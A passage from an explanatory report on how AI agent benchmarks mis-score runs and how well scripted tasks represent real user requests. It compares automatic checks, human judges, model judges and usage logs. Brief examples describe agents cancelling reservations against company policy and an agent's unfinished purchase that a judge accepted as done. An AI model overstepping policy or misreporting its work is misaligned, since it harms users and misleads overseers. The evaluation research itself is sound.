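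Automatic checks and human judges also disagree on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, collected 2,160 runs and had two people label 120 of them, weighted to represent the whole set. The benchmark's own check wrongly passed 7.0% of runs and wrongly failed 11.2%. Because these errors partly cancelled out, its success rate was only about 4 points below the human one, even though its verdict differed on 18% of runs. A language model judging the transcripts wrongly passed 39.9% of runs and wrongly failed 1.8%, so its success rate was 38 points too high.

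### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small comparison of automatic tests and human review for code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the tests written by the original human programmers 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its solutions to judge whether the project could adopt them without substantial further work.

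None of the 15 solutions were good enough to adopt, including the four that had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't do what the task required. The reviewers estimated that fixing these four would take 26 minutes on average, while the original programmers had needed 1.3 hours for a typical task. But four is a small sample, and even if 30% of solutions that pass the tests were good enough to adopt, a sample that size would contain none 24% of the time.

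In a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. This version of SWE-bench has 500 tasks that people have screened for faulty tests. The maintainers reviewed 296 solutions by five AI models, covering 95 tasks, and 47 solutions by people. METR didn't tell them which solutions were by people, and asked them to ignore missing tests, the most common fault in the earlier study.

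The projects had adopted all 47 human solutions, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides the acceptance rate for AI solutions by 0.68. On average, the AI solutions' test pass rate was 34.9 percentage points higher than their acceptance rate before this adjustment and 24.2 points higher after it. These gaps imply that about 58% of the AI solutions passed the tests and 23% would have satisfied a maintainer, or 33% after the adjustment.

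The adjustment assumes that maintainers turn down good AI solutions as often as good human ones. It also relies on only 47 solutions, so the 68% has a standard error of about 7 points. Even if the true figure were 54%, two standard errors lower, the gap would still be about 16 points, so noise in the baseline is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Maintainers rejected solutions for poor code quality, for breaking other code, or for failing to fix the reported problem. The last two are false passes by almost anyone's standard. The importance of code quality depends more on the user, since someone who needs a script to run once may not care whether it follows a project's conventions. The agents had only one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of these faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5,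 so the size of the gap may be out of date. It is also unclear whether the gap was growing, because the evidence for this largely disappears when the comparison includes only the best model at each date.

False failures seem to be rare on this benchmark. The maintainers looked at failed solutions to 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected valid work.

### Web and desktop agents

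For web agents, by contrast, the checks mostly err by failing runs that human judges accept. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025), six experts labeled 1,302 runs from five benchmarks. Experts accepted 83.8% of the runs that the benchmarks' own rules had passed, but the rules had passed only 55.9% of the runs that experts accepted. One question was which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answered in a full sentence failed because the rule required exactly "Acadia National Park".

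The error wasn't the same size for every agent. These are the success rates on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of common kinds of website:

| Agent | Experts | Rules | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The experts preferred GPT-4o to Qwen2.5-VL by 9 points, but both automatic methods put Qwen2.5-VL ahead. Subtracting the same amount from every score wouldn't correct their ranking.

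In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) used two language models and two groups of people to examine 150 recorded failures from four web benchmarks and the desktop benchmark OSWorld. They concluded that 10.7% were false failures and another 4.7% came from broken tasks, such as a request for the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery.

That 10.7% is a share of recorded failures, while the 44% reported by Lù and colleagues is the share of good runs that rules reject, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If experts accepted 30 of 100 runs, rules with the error rates in *AgentRewardBench* would pass 17 of those 30, fail the other 13, and also pass 3 bad runs. Of the 80 recorded failures, 13, or about 16%, would be wrong. The remaining difference between 16% and 10.7% could easily be due to chance or to the mix of benchmarks.

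Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so they couldn't find false passes. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that a check of every run OSWorld's scripts had passed in one experiment found no false passes. The scripts did produce false failures. In one task, the agent had to identify a mountain in a photograph and rename the file after it. The agent chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only names such as "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg".

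Whether an automatic check is too lenient or too strict probably depends on what it inspects. Software tests check how code behaves but not whether anyone could maintain it, so they pass some unacceptable work. Scripts that compare an answer with a short list, like those in the Playhouse, tend to reject acceptable answers instead.

### A correct list with an extra answer

Whether a verdict is a false failure can depend on who will use the result. Zhu and colleagues' benchmark of simulated devices has 46 test tasks that ask for a list. One tells the agent to "check the current noise in the trunk" of a car and then say which of three areas have a different noise level. GPT-6 Astra read the trunk's level, 40, and correctly identified the cabin and the exterior. It submitted 40 as one answer and the list as another. The model failed the task because the check accepted only the list.

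Astra failed 132 of its 138 attempts at such tasks. In 129 of those failures, it gave the correct list plus an extra answer of this kind. If the check had ignored the extra answers, Astra's success rate would have been 98% instead of 4.3%.

The agent can reasonably be blamed. The benchmark's rules require one answer per question, in order, and Astra was told to check the trunk's noise level, not to report it. A program that used the first answer would receive a number instead of the list it needed. The rule is also possible to follow, since GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded on 85.5% of the same tasks.

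But the benchmark is supposed to represent people talking to their devices. Someone who hears that the trunk is at 40 and that the cabin and exterior are different has the information they asked for, so by that person's standard these are false failures. The check measures whether the agent follows the answer format, which is worth knowing, but scoring format separately would also show whether the agent found the right areas. Accepting the 129 attempts would move Astra ahead of Terra in the overall ranking. Astra's score on the whole benchmark would rise from 82.0% to 83.7%, while Terra, now at 82.6%, could gain at most 0.3 points from its own failures on these tasks.

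In another case from Zhu and colleagues' paper, the benchmark is clearly at fault. The question was which of two areas of the car had the lower volume, and the readings were 20 and 60, but the stored answer was an empty list. Language models sorted all 27,252 failures by cause and attributed only 212 to faults in the task or its evaluation. That count depends on what qualifies as such a fault, because the models mostly classified Astra's extra answers as errors in coordinating the parts of a task.

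### How far people agree

Raw agreement between two judges can be high simply because both accept most runs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of runs on which the judges agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each accepts a run. In the invented example above, the check and the person agree on 60% of runs but would agree on 52% by chance, so κ is only 0.17.

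| Study | What two people or groups judged | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues | whether a web task succeeded | 89.3% | – |
| Dong and colleagues | whether a recorded failure was correct | 85.6% | 0.59 |
| Im | whether the agent handled the request correctly | 84.2% | 0.69 |
| Im | whether the agent was right to change the data or leave it alone | 75.0% | 0.48 |
| Im | whether the agent obeyed company policy | 74.2% | 0.31 |

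Dong and colleagues' figures come from runs deliberately chosen to be difficult. The low agreement on policy is more worrying, because Im's two annotators had already met to clarify the criterion and rejudged every run.

These figures partly support the objection that human judgement is too noisy, and too easily impressed, to serve as a standard. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) provides direct evidence that raters can be too generous. An expert rechecked 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's annotators had accepted, and rejected eight. In one of the eight, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot.

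With 30 runs, the true error rate could be from about 14% to 44%. These mistakes would make the rules look worse than they are, because a rule that correctly rejected the phone screenshot is counted as wrongly failing a good run. If 27 of every 100 accepted runs were really failures and the rules had rejected all 27, the rules would have passed 56 of 73 good runs, or 77% instead of 56%. Even under this assumption, which is the most favourable to the rules, they would still reject almost a quarter of good runs.

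Human judges can also be strict. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human solutions that their own projects had adopted. The annotators in DeepMind's Playhouse were right about 90% of the time, but they rejected some attempts for trivial reasons.

One way to test an automatic check is to compare how often people disagree with it and how often they disagree with each other. In a study by Lù and colleagues, two expert annotators disagreed on 10.7% of GPT-4o's WebArena runs. The rule-based check's success rate for the same agent was 16.7 points below the experts', so the check must have disagreed with them on at least 16.7% of runs. Random mistakes by the annotators are unlikely to explain such a one-sided difference. On τ²-bench, the annotators initially disagreed about task success on 15.8% of runs, and the check differed from their final labels on 18%. That check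 may therefore be about as reliable as a single annotator, and it is hard to say which is wrong when they disagree.

### Model judges

If language models could reproduce human verdicts, researchers could apply a human standard to millions of runs. But a consistent model isn't necessarily accurate. Im's judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a run twice, yet agreed with people about task success on only 58% of runs.

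The judge was particularly poor at noticing forbidden actions. In 11 of the labelled runs, the agent changed data when it shouldn't have, for example by cancelling a reservation against company policy. The judge passed all 11, even when given the policy. A judge based on the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol passed six without the policy. With it, that judge caught all 11 but also rejected most of the runs that people considered correct. A simple rule that compares whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred also caught all 11, as expected, because Im used the same comparison to define the group.

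Model judges can also accept an agent's account of what it did without checking it. In one of Lù and colleagues' examples, a user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge described it as purchased. None of the 12 judges in that study had a precision above 70%, meaning that people rejected at least 30% of the runs each judge passed.

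Other automatic judges agree with people much more often. *CUA-Universe* (2026) compares a model judge with three people who scored runs in 16 applications without seeing the model's scores. Of 480 runs that the model accepted, people considered 475 fully successful and the other five partly successful. Of 480 that it rejected, people considered 25 fully successful. Weighted to match the real mix of runs, agreement was 97.0%, with a κ of 0.94.

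These studies used different tasks, models and prompts, so it is hard to tell why this judge did so well. The evidence it received is probably part of the reason. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, the number of false failures their two models detected fell from 14 to 8 and from 10 to 6. A developer who wants to use a model judge should therefore compare its verdicts with human judgments on the developer's own tasks, including runs in which the agent did something forbidden.

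### Better verdicts on the same tasks

Comparing automatic checks with human verdicts improves the estimate of how often an agent satisfies people on tasks already in the scripted set. In the worked example with four types of request, suppose the check passes 90% of type A runs but human judges accept only 80%. The forecast range shifts from 0.54–0.84 to 0.50–0.80. The new range is more accurate, but it is just as wide because types C and D are still untested.

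The same limit applies to METR's maintainers. They know their projects' needs well, but they reviewed only solutions to tasks already in SWE-bench. Even if they had agreed with every test, the benchmark would still consist mostly of bug fixes. Finding out what else people want from a coding agent would require asking those people or recording their requests.

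## Instructions collected by survey or from paid annotators

Asking people for instructions is easier than recording their requests, but what they write depends on what researchers show them first. Someone who has just seen a robot put a watch on a table will probably write an instruction about a watch and a table.

### The case for natural data

de Vries and colleagues argue that research on language interfaces should have ecological validity, a term from psychology meaning that the findings hold in the situations where people would use them. Their argument goes roughly like this:

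1. A language interface is worth building if it helps some group of people do a task better than their current tools do.
2. What those people ask for, and how they word it, depends on who they are, what they need and whom they think they are talking to.
3. Most benchmarks get their instructions elsewhere, from programs, invented games, people who would never use the interface, or people following a script. Some also allow only a single message.
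4. Better scores on these benchmarks may therefore not make the interface more useful.

De Vries and colleagues recommend that researchers find prospective users and record them in a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a person secretly acts as the machine. The researchers then train a model on the recordings and have the same kind of users judge it. The secrecy matters because people adjust their language to the listener. For *NatSGD* (2024), a hidden operator controlled a robot that participants believed was autonomous, and gave it a puzzled expression when a command was unclear. De Vries and colleagues don't insist on the deception, since the operator's slow replies may reveal it.

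The inference from unnatural data to misleading scores has the least support. Their main evidence for it is the blind people's questions, and they claim only that it is unclear whether progress on such benchmarks carries over to real use.

One reply is that researchers need controlled data to find out what an agent has understood. For *ALFRED*, Shridhar, Han and colleagues (2019) chose household tasks to make it harder for an agent to succeed by ignoring the instruction and always doing the most common task. If apples had come up more often than plungers, their program favoured plungers, although no home has the resulting mix of objects.

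de Vries and colleagues accept part of this reply. They consider artificial tasks useful for trying out new ideas but not for small improvements, and they would start by making only the test data natural. This seems a sensible compromise. A balanced set can show whether an agent pays attention to the word "plunger", but it takes natural data to show how often that matters.

### Describing what a planner did

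To build ALFRED, Shridhar and colleagues used a planner to complete 8,055 tasks in simulated rooms. They made a video of each task and divided it into segments. Workers on Mechanical Turk then wrote instructions for a "smart robot" to do the same task, with one instruction per segment and a one-sentence summary of the goal. At least three workers wrote instructions for each video.

The workers had to interpret whatever the planner had done. In one video, the robot picks up a book and turns on a lamp. One worker summarized this as "Read a book by lamp light", another as "Examine a book with a lamp" and a third as "Pick up a book and turn on a lamp". In another video, the planner slices a lettuce, chills a slice in the fridge and leaves it on the counter, so three people wrote requests for that. The instructions for individual segments, such as "Turn left, go forward past the counter", are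 even less like the requests people would usually make.

Quality control may have narrowed the wording further. Other workers read the three descriptions without seeing the video and voted out any that seemed to describe different actions. The rejected descriptions contained mistakes such as "egg" for "potato", but the vote could also remove a correct description that used an unexpected name for something, as real users do.

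The team collected up to six descriptions for each of more than 700 of the videos. Workers after the first three introduced fewer than ten new words on average. This is a good reason to stop at three descriptions per video, but it doesn't show that the descriptions cover everything people would ask for.

The setters in DeepMind's Playhouse had more freedom, since they saw at most a short cue and made up the instruction themselves. EMMA's 14-point drop on sentences written by Mechanical Turk workers might also have been different if the writers had wanted the chores done.

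### Paraphrasing a grammar

Herzig and Berant (2019), in *Don't paraphrase, detect! Rapid and Effective Data Collection for Semantic Parsing*, measured how much this kind of data collection can reduce the accuracy of programs that turn a question into a formal database query. The Overnight method, a common way to make training data for these programs, uses a grammar to generate queries, each with a clumsy English version that workers paraphrase. One worker paraphrased "river that traverses california and that has the largest length" as "What river that traverses California has the largest length?" The matching question in the original data was "What is the longest river in California?"

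Write z for a query and x for the sentence that expresses it. Then

p(x, z) = p(z) × p(x | z)

where p(z) is how often people want each query and p(x | z) is how they word it. Training data can misrepresent either one. To measure both effects, Herzig and Berant used GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography, and Scholar, a set about academic papers. They treated the questions already in these sets as the real ones.

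The grammar's queries differed greatly from the real ones. For geography, 55% contained a negation, compared with 1% of the real ones. Ignoring specific names such as "California", the grammar's 4,480 geography queries covered the forms of 77% of the real geography questions, and its 2,283 queries about papers covered 64% of the real questions about papers. Allowing one more level of complexity would have raised both figures to about 90%, but workers would have had to paraphrase 249,617 geography queries and 91,739 queries about papers. Many would also have been pointless. Herzig and Berant inspected 100 of the simpler geography queries and considered 31 unlikely to come up. For Scholar, the grammar could generate a query for the sum of the publication years of all papers on a topic.

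To isolate the effect of wording, they took the real queries, generated the clumsy English for each, and had 12 graduate students paraphrase it. They told the students to depart clearly from the original wording and corrected typos afterwards. The table shows how often programs trained on each kind of data answered real questions correctly.

| Training data | GeoQuery | Scholar |
|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 86.3% | 83.4% |
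| Real queries, paraphrased by students | 77.7% | 73.5% |
| Grammar's queries, paraphrased by crowdworkers | 61.9% | 40.8% |
| Real questions, matched to queries by crowdworkers | 72.0% | 69.2% |

Differences in wording alone lowered scores by 8.6 points on GeoQuery and 9.9 on Scholar. Scores fell by a further 15.8 and 32.7 points, probably mostly because of the queries the grammar generated, although the crowdworkers may also have written worse paraphrases than the students.

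The program trained on the grammar's queries did much worse on real questions when the grammar had produced no query of the same form. On GeoQuery, it answered 79% of questions correctly if the grammar had produced such a query and 11% if it hadn't. On Scholar, the figures were 66% and 5%. The lower bound in the worked example with four request types is based on the assumption that an agent fails every request of a missing type, which was nearly true here. Multiplying coverage by accuracy on the covered questions gives 60% for GeoQuery and 42% for Scholar, close to the 61.9% and 40.8% in the table.

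Today's language models would probably lose fewer points because of wording. Even in 2019, replacing an older way of representing words with a newer one reduced that loss from 13.3 to 8.6 points on GeoQuery and from 11.0 to 9.9 on Scholar.

To remedy this, Herzig and Berant start from real questions, taken from a query log or from people trying out a prototype. Software compares each question with the grammar's clumsy sentences and shows a worker the five closest. The worker picks the one with the same meaning, or none. The software learns from these choices, and the process repeats with the remaining questions until a round produces no new matches.

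Workers matched 89% of the questions this way. Average accuracy was 70.6%, compared with 51.3% for paraphrasing, and the matching cost $155 instead of $515. The wording stays natural because the workers don't write anything. But accuracy was still 14 points lower than with the original data, partly because workers sometimes chose a sentence that was close but wrong. The method also can't label questions that the grammar can't express, and a developer with a completely new product may have no real questions to start from.

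### Asking people what they want robots to do

In *BEHAVIOR-1K*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) focused on what to ask of a robot rather than how to word it. They collected 540 activities from surveys of how people spend their time, added titles from more than 180,000 how-to articles, and removed duplicates and anything their simulator couldn't handle, which left 2,090 activities.

They then recruited 1,461 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk. Each person rated activities in batches of 50, on a scale from 1 to 10, for "how much you want a robot to do this activity for you". Every activity received 50 ratings, and the averages ranged from 1.9 to 9.3. Scrubbing the bathroom floor was among the highest-rated activities, and playing games was among the lowest. In small pilots, replacing "robot" with "assistant" or "automation" made no significant difference.

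The benchmark consists of the 909 highest-rated activities and 91 from an earlier benchmark whose tasks researchers had chosen. The 909 make up over two fifths of the list, and the average rating was only 5.16, so the benchmark probably includes some activities that people didn't want much.

Before the survey, Li and colleagues removed activities that the simulator could not support. These were steaming clothes, sweetening food and everything that involves other people or live animals, such as feeding the dog. If respondents had rated these activities before they were removed, the ratings would have shown how much demand the benchmark misses.

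The ratings also don't show how often people would make a request. Suppose people rate cleaning the bathtub 9 and clearing the table 6, but clean the bathtub once a month and clear the table three times a day. A robot that did both would get about 90 requests to clear the table for every one to clean the bathtub. *Why Automate This?* (2025) combines the ratings with data on how much time Americans spend on activities and how they feel about them, to study why people want some chores automated. Similar time-use data could help estimate how often people would make each request, although hours spent on a chore don't equal the number of requests.

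Respondents rated activities that the researchers had already named, so the survey does not show how people would phrase instructions. Fewer than 6% of respondents reported a disability, though Li and colleagues note that disabled and elderly people are often expected to benefit from such robots.

In *PAIR*, Pyo, Kim and colleagues (2026) let people write their own requests. They showed 129 participants household scenes with smart appliances, described a robot that could handle objects and control the appliances remotely, and asked "What would you ask the robot to do?" After screening, they had 1,443 requests from 108 people. 58% of the requests involved checking a device or waiting for something to happen, which a template such as "put A in B" can't express.

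These requests still can't serve as a reference distribution. The researchers had assigned the device for 1,169 of them, so the number of requests about ovens is weak evidence of how often people would want help with an oven. To build their benchmark, Pyo and colleagues kept the 871 requests that needed both a device and physical work. They removed 327 that their simulator couldn't run and another 148 in basic filtering, then picked 40 of the remaining 396. The two robot models they trained completed none of the 120 test episodes, and most failures came from moving around, grasping things or operating doors. It is therefore too early to tell how much people's choice of requests matters for these robots.

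People would also want to ask robots questions. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), participants watched videos or read descriptions of robots doing chores and wrote what they would ask the robot. But the participants were only imagining a robot, and people who live with one may find new uses for it.

### Signs that a test set is close to its script

What the writers saw is the easiest influence to check. If it included a sentence, researchers can measure how many of its words the writers reused. Writers can also pick up habits from the examples in their guidelines, which *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) calls instruction bias. Readers can sometimes tell how a sentence was produced without seeing the original prompt. De Vries and colleagues describe a set of database questions written by 11 computer science students, who had to cover certain kinds of query. One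 asks about customers who "bought product 'food' at least once", which sounds more like a database query than a question.

The share of unique sentences can be a misleading measure of how varied a dataset's language is. Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, compared ALFRED with SCOUT, a collection of unscripted conversations in which people direct a robot from place to place. About 80% of ALFRED's sentences are unique, compared with 39% of SCOUT's, partly because people often repeat short commands. But the average overlap in wording between random pairs of sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.21 for ALFRED and 0.07 for SCOUT. ALFRED's sentences are repeated less often than SCOUT's but resemble each other more, so it is better to measure overlap as well.

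Unusual proportions are another warning sign, such as plungers coming up as often as apples. Wanna and colleagues found negation in fewer than 2% of instructions even in the unscripted conversations, so a lack of it is not a warning sign. The 55% rate in Herzig and Berant's grammar is much more suspicious.

A collection in which every instruction makes sense on its own is also suspicious. De Vries and colleagues cite a Wizard-of-Oz study in which 36% of people's database questions depended on earlier ones. In another, someone who had asked for the largest disk under $40,000 then asked, "The largest under $50 000?"

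Researchers who can get even a small second set of instructions, from people who had a reason to ask, can compare an agent's scores on the two sets. All of Herzig and Berant's programs scored above 80% on held-out questions collected in the same way as their training data, including the one that answered only 41% of the real Scholar questions. A test set from the same paraphrasers would therefore not have revealed this weakness.

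## Comparing generated tasks with logs of real requests

A deployed system can record requests that people make for their own reasons. OpenAI drew on its customers' prompts for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers compared InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 tuned on FLAN and T0, two large public collections of language tasks. They concluded that such collections don't reflect how people use the models, because the collections favour tasks that software can grade, such as classification and question answering, and because it is hard to collect inputs as varied as those that real users care about.

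Unlike the other models, InstructGPT was also trained on human feedback, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tasks. More recent studies compare the tasks themselves.

### Putting both sets under one list of types

Researchers sample the log, remove private data and irrelevant messages, label the remaining requests and the scripted tasks with the same list of types, and compare the proportions of each type, though every step can change the result.

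Shi and colleagues sampled about 20,000 sessions from one coding agent's traffic in June and July 2026, taking roughly equal numbers from each day. This gives extra weight to sessions from quiet days. If a weekday had 10,000 sessions and a Sunday had 2,000, each Sunday session would be five times as likely to be sampled as each weekday session.

The comparison used only data from users who had consented, with sensitive details removed first. Replacing a name with a placeholder does little harm, but some requests are entirely private. If a filter drops every message about a medical result, the comparison can't show that the scripted set has no such tasks.

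Filtering for relevance left 14,603 code-related sessions. Other studies filter much more heavily, and the items they drop may differ from those they keep. Kim and colleagues checked for this in their benchmark tasks and found that the 381 they kept were not easier or smaller than the 848 they excluded, and did not come from just a few projects. The same check would be useful for logs.

Shi and colleagues derived their list of task types from real users' requests. It has 171 categories on six axes, including settings where people use the results, such as takeout food and group buying. A list made this way distinguishes between the things users ask for, but it may lump together scripted tasks that no user requested. For measuring coverage, that is probably better than a list that distinguishes between scripted tasks but lumps together real requests.

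The types can be behaviours rather than topics. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares how people and simulated users behave in coding and writing tasks. It reports a large gap across 24 simulators, although simulators with complementary behaviour came closer to real users when combined than each did alone.

### Coding requests and SWE-bench

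Shi and colleagues compared the coding sessions with 1,531 tasks from three versions of SWE-bench: 500 from Verified, 300 from Multilingual and 731 from Pro. They also selected 300 sessions as candidates for their own benchmark. The table gives each set's total variation distance from the 14,603 sessions.

| Axis | Categories | SWE-bench | The 300 selected sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad task type | 10 | 0.724 | 0.012 |
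| Detailed task type | 37 | 0.788 | 0.019 |
| Setting in which the result is used | 46 | 0.572 | 0.022 |
| Broad technical domain | 10 | 0.229 | 0.007 |
| Detailed technical domain | 51 | 0.532 | 0.023 |
| User's role | 17 | 0.249 | 0.006 |

Bug fixing accounts for 67.4% of SWE-bench but only 13.8% of the sessions that have a task type. Programming itself is the setting for 98.6% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 41.8% of the sessions. People also use coding agents for finance, games or schoolwork, and about a third of the sessions came from people not labeled as software developers.

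On some axes, the distance between SWE-bench and the traffic depends on the SWE-bench version. For the detailed technical domain, the distance is 0.455 for Pro, 0.693 for Verified and 0.734 for Multilingual. For detailed task types, all three are far from the traffic, at 0.789 or more.

All SWE-bench tasks count as programming, which makes up 53.1% of the labelled sessions. Even if an agent's SWE-bench success rate held for every kind of programming request from users, its success rate on the other 46.9% would be unknown, so its overall rate could fall anywhere in a range about 47 percentage points wide.

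The 13.8% figure depends heavily on the list of types. Kim and colleagues sorted the requests in a different log into two types, bug fixes and feature requests. They report that 88% of all prompts gave little beyond the problem statement, as did 85.5% of the bug fixes and 91.1% of the feature requests, so between 46% and 64% of the prompts must have been bug fixes. The two logs have different users and the researchers filtered them differently, but much of the gap between that share and 13.8% probably comes from having two types instead of 37.

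### Why some of these distances mislead

The distances for the 300 selected sessions are close to zero because Shi and colleagues chose the sessions to match the traffic's mix of categories. They set a target for each category by multiplying its share of the traffic by 300 and rounding to a whole number. They then added sessions one at a time, always taking the one whose labels did most to fill the remaining shortfalls. If the target was 22 bug fixes and 11 had been chosen, another bug fix would score 0.5 (the 11 still needed divided by 22), plus the scores for its labels on the other five axes.

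A low distance on these axes therefore shows that the selection procedure worked, but it is weak evidence that the sessions are representative in other respects, such as difficulty. The procedure also balances each axis separately, which can leave the combinations wrong. Suppose half of all requests come from students who want bugs fixed and half from developers who want new features. A set split half and half between students who want features and developers who want bugs fixed would match perfectly on both axes, even though neither combination occurs in the real requests.

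Shi and colleagues screened the 300 sessions for clarity, difficulty and feasibility, which left 129 tasks in the final benchmark. They tried to preserve the proportions during screening, but the distances in the table are for the original 300 sessions. Because the screening removed trivial edits and simple lookups, the final tasks are probably harder than the average request.

Comparing generated tasks with real prompts is a better test when it uses a property that played no part in selecting the tasks. Kim and colleagues matched their rewritten tasks to real prompts in style and in the kinds of information they contain, but not directly in length. The average lengths were still almost equal, at 1,417 characters for the tasks and 1,427 for the prompts, while the averages for conventional benchmarks ranged from 1,672 to 2,776. The match is informative because the averages could easily have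 differed, although equal averages can hide very different spreads.

Another reason the distance of 0.724 for broad task types is misleading is that it counts sessions without a task type as a category that SWE-bench lacks. Only 7,590 of the 14,603 sessions have a task type, and the distance drops to 0.47 when the rest are left out. All three versions of SWE-bench have the same distance for broad task types because each consists entirely of programming. For detailed task types, the published counts imply that leaving out the unlabelled sessions would reduce the distance from 0.788 to between 0.59 and 0.72.

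The missing labels also inflate the measured match between the 300 selected sessions and the traffic. Of the selected sessions, 142 have no task type, almost the same proportion as in the traffic. The calculation counts this as a match, even though two sessions without a label may have nothing in common.

Whether 0.47 or 0.72 is closer to the truth depends on what the unlabelled sessions contain. Shi and colleagues explain that some requests combine several goals or involve specialized work that fits no category, and these may be unlike anything in SWE-bench. But the technical domain labels suggest that many unlabelled sessions are fairly ordinary. About 2,070 sessions (14.2% of the total) have debugging as their domain, twice the number labelled as bug fixes, whereas the two labels are about equally common in SWE-bench. Many of the unlabelled sessions therefore probably involve debugging,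 and 0.72 overstates the difference.

### A robot vacuum's instructions

Before using distances to compare proportions, a developer may want to know whether a task generator produces the right kinds of task at all. Zhu and colleagues tested this for a robot vacuum cleaner, using 854 different instructions that they grouped into 172 intents. Instructions with the same intent had the same action and direction but could differ in wording or in details such as a time.

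Their generator first writes a simulated device from a description, then derives tasks from the device's functions. They ran it on three inputs: a brief description of about 60 characters, an overview of about 770, and the full technical protocol of almost 90,000. They generated 1,000 tasks from each resulting device, and GPT-6.1 Sol decided which reference instructions those tasks matched.

With the full protocol, the tasks matched 81.6% of the instructions and 69.8% of the intents. With only the brief description, they matched 15.2% of the instructions. Codex, a general coding agent, matched slightly more (20.6%) from the same description. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to Codex making better use of what the model already knew about such devices.

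The generator mostly missed intents that appear in few of the reference instructions, which is why its tasks matched 81.6% of instructions but covered only 69.8% of intents. An intent counts as covered if the tasks match at least one of its instructions, so every instruction for the 52 missed intents is among the 157 unmatched ones. The missed intents therefore average at most about three instructions each, while the 120 covered intents average at least 5.8.

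The instructions come from industrial test cases rather than user logs, though, so those that are rare in this collection may be common in people's homes. Someone who writes test cases may include each function a few times, whether owners use it daily or never. The 81.6% is a share of a manufacturer's list, and nobody knows what share of owners' requests it represents. The test cases also came from the same source as the protocol, so the generator had a detailed description of the functions the test writers probably had in mind. A developer who has to guess what owners will want might do considerably worse.

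The collection contains some requests that would be hard to derive from a list of functions, including gestures, requests to follow someone, and conversations in which the robot has to ask for a missing detail. Zhu and colleagues kept these in the total, so the percentage is not inflated by their omission. But they matched the generated tasks by what the robot had to do, so the result does not show whether the wording was realistic.

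They also plotted coverage for smaller samples, from 10 tasks up to 1,000, to see how it grows. If m of the 1,000 tasks match an instruction, a random sample of n tasks covers that instruction with a probability of about

1 − (1 − n/1000)^m

A random sample of 100 of the 1,000 tasks would almost certainly cover an instruction that 50 tasks match, but would have only a 10% chance of covering one that a single task matches. Coverage therefore rises quickly at first, as common matches enter the sample, and then more slowly. If it is still rising at 1,000 tasks, generating more should increase coverage. If it is flat, the generator probably can't produce the missing tasks, and the developer has to change the generator or give it more information about the device.

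### When a few requests dominate

The frequency of each type of request matters even if the scripted set includes every type. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) studied a Warsaw university faculty's chatbot, which finds relevant web pages and has a language model answer from them. They generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's pages with Google's Gemini Notebook and collected 322 from 89 students. The chatbot had no users yet, so they elicited the students' questions through a survey about real needs, asking what the students had recently needed to know.

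| | Generated questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Pages needed to answer them | 165 | 53 |
| Share answered by the three most requested pages | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| Share about class schedules | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| Share about internships | 9.7% | 2.2% |

The academic calendar had a category of its own, with 7.5% of the students' questions and none of the generated ones.

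Kucia and Gawlik measured how often the right page was among the five the system retrieved. They could do this for 165 of the students' questions. Depending on the configuration, the system retrieved the right page for 82–90% of the generated questions and 53–55% of the students'.

They then considered a system that ignores the question and always returns the five most requested pages. It would score 0.233 on the generated questions and 0.545 on the students' questions. The best real configuration also scored 0.545 on the students' questions, so by this measure it did no better. The fixed list has an unfair advantage, because the researchers chose its pages using the same questions they scored it on. Even so, a developer who saw only the 0.545 might believe the search was working reasonably well.

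Kucia and Gawlik also argue that generated questions can lead developers to choose the wrong system. Adding keyword matching to the search raised the score on generated questions from 0.849 to 0.896, but lowered it on the students' questions from 0.545 to 0.527. The drop is three questions out of 165, which could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude only that keyword matching had no visible benefit for the students. It also increased the average response time from 1.57 to 2.70 seconds.

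The smaller number of student questions doesn't explain the difference in topics. When Kucia and Gawlik drew random samples of 165 generated questions, each sample's mix of topics stayed close to the full set's. On a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, the typical difference was 0.016, compared with 0.203 between the generated questions and the students'. This check is useful in any such comparison, because even two samples from the same log will differ somewhat by chance.

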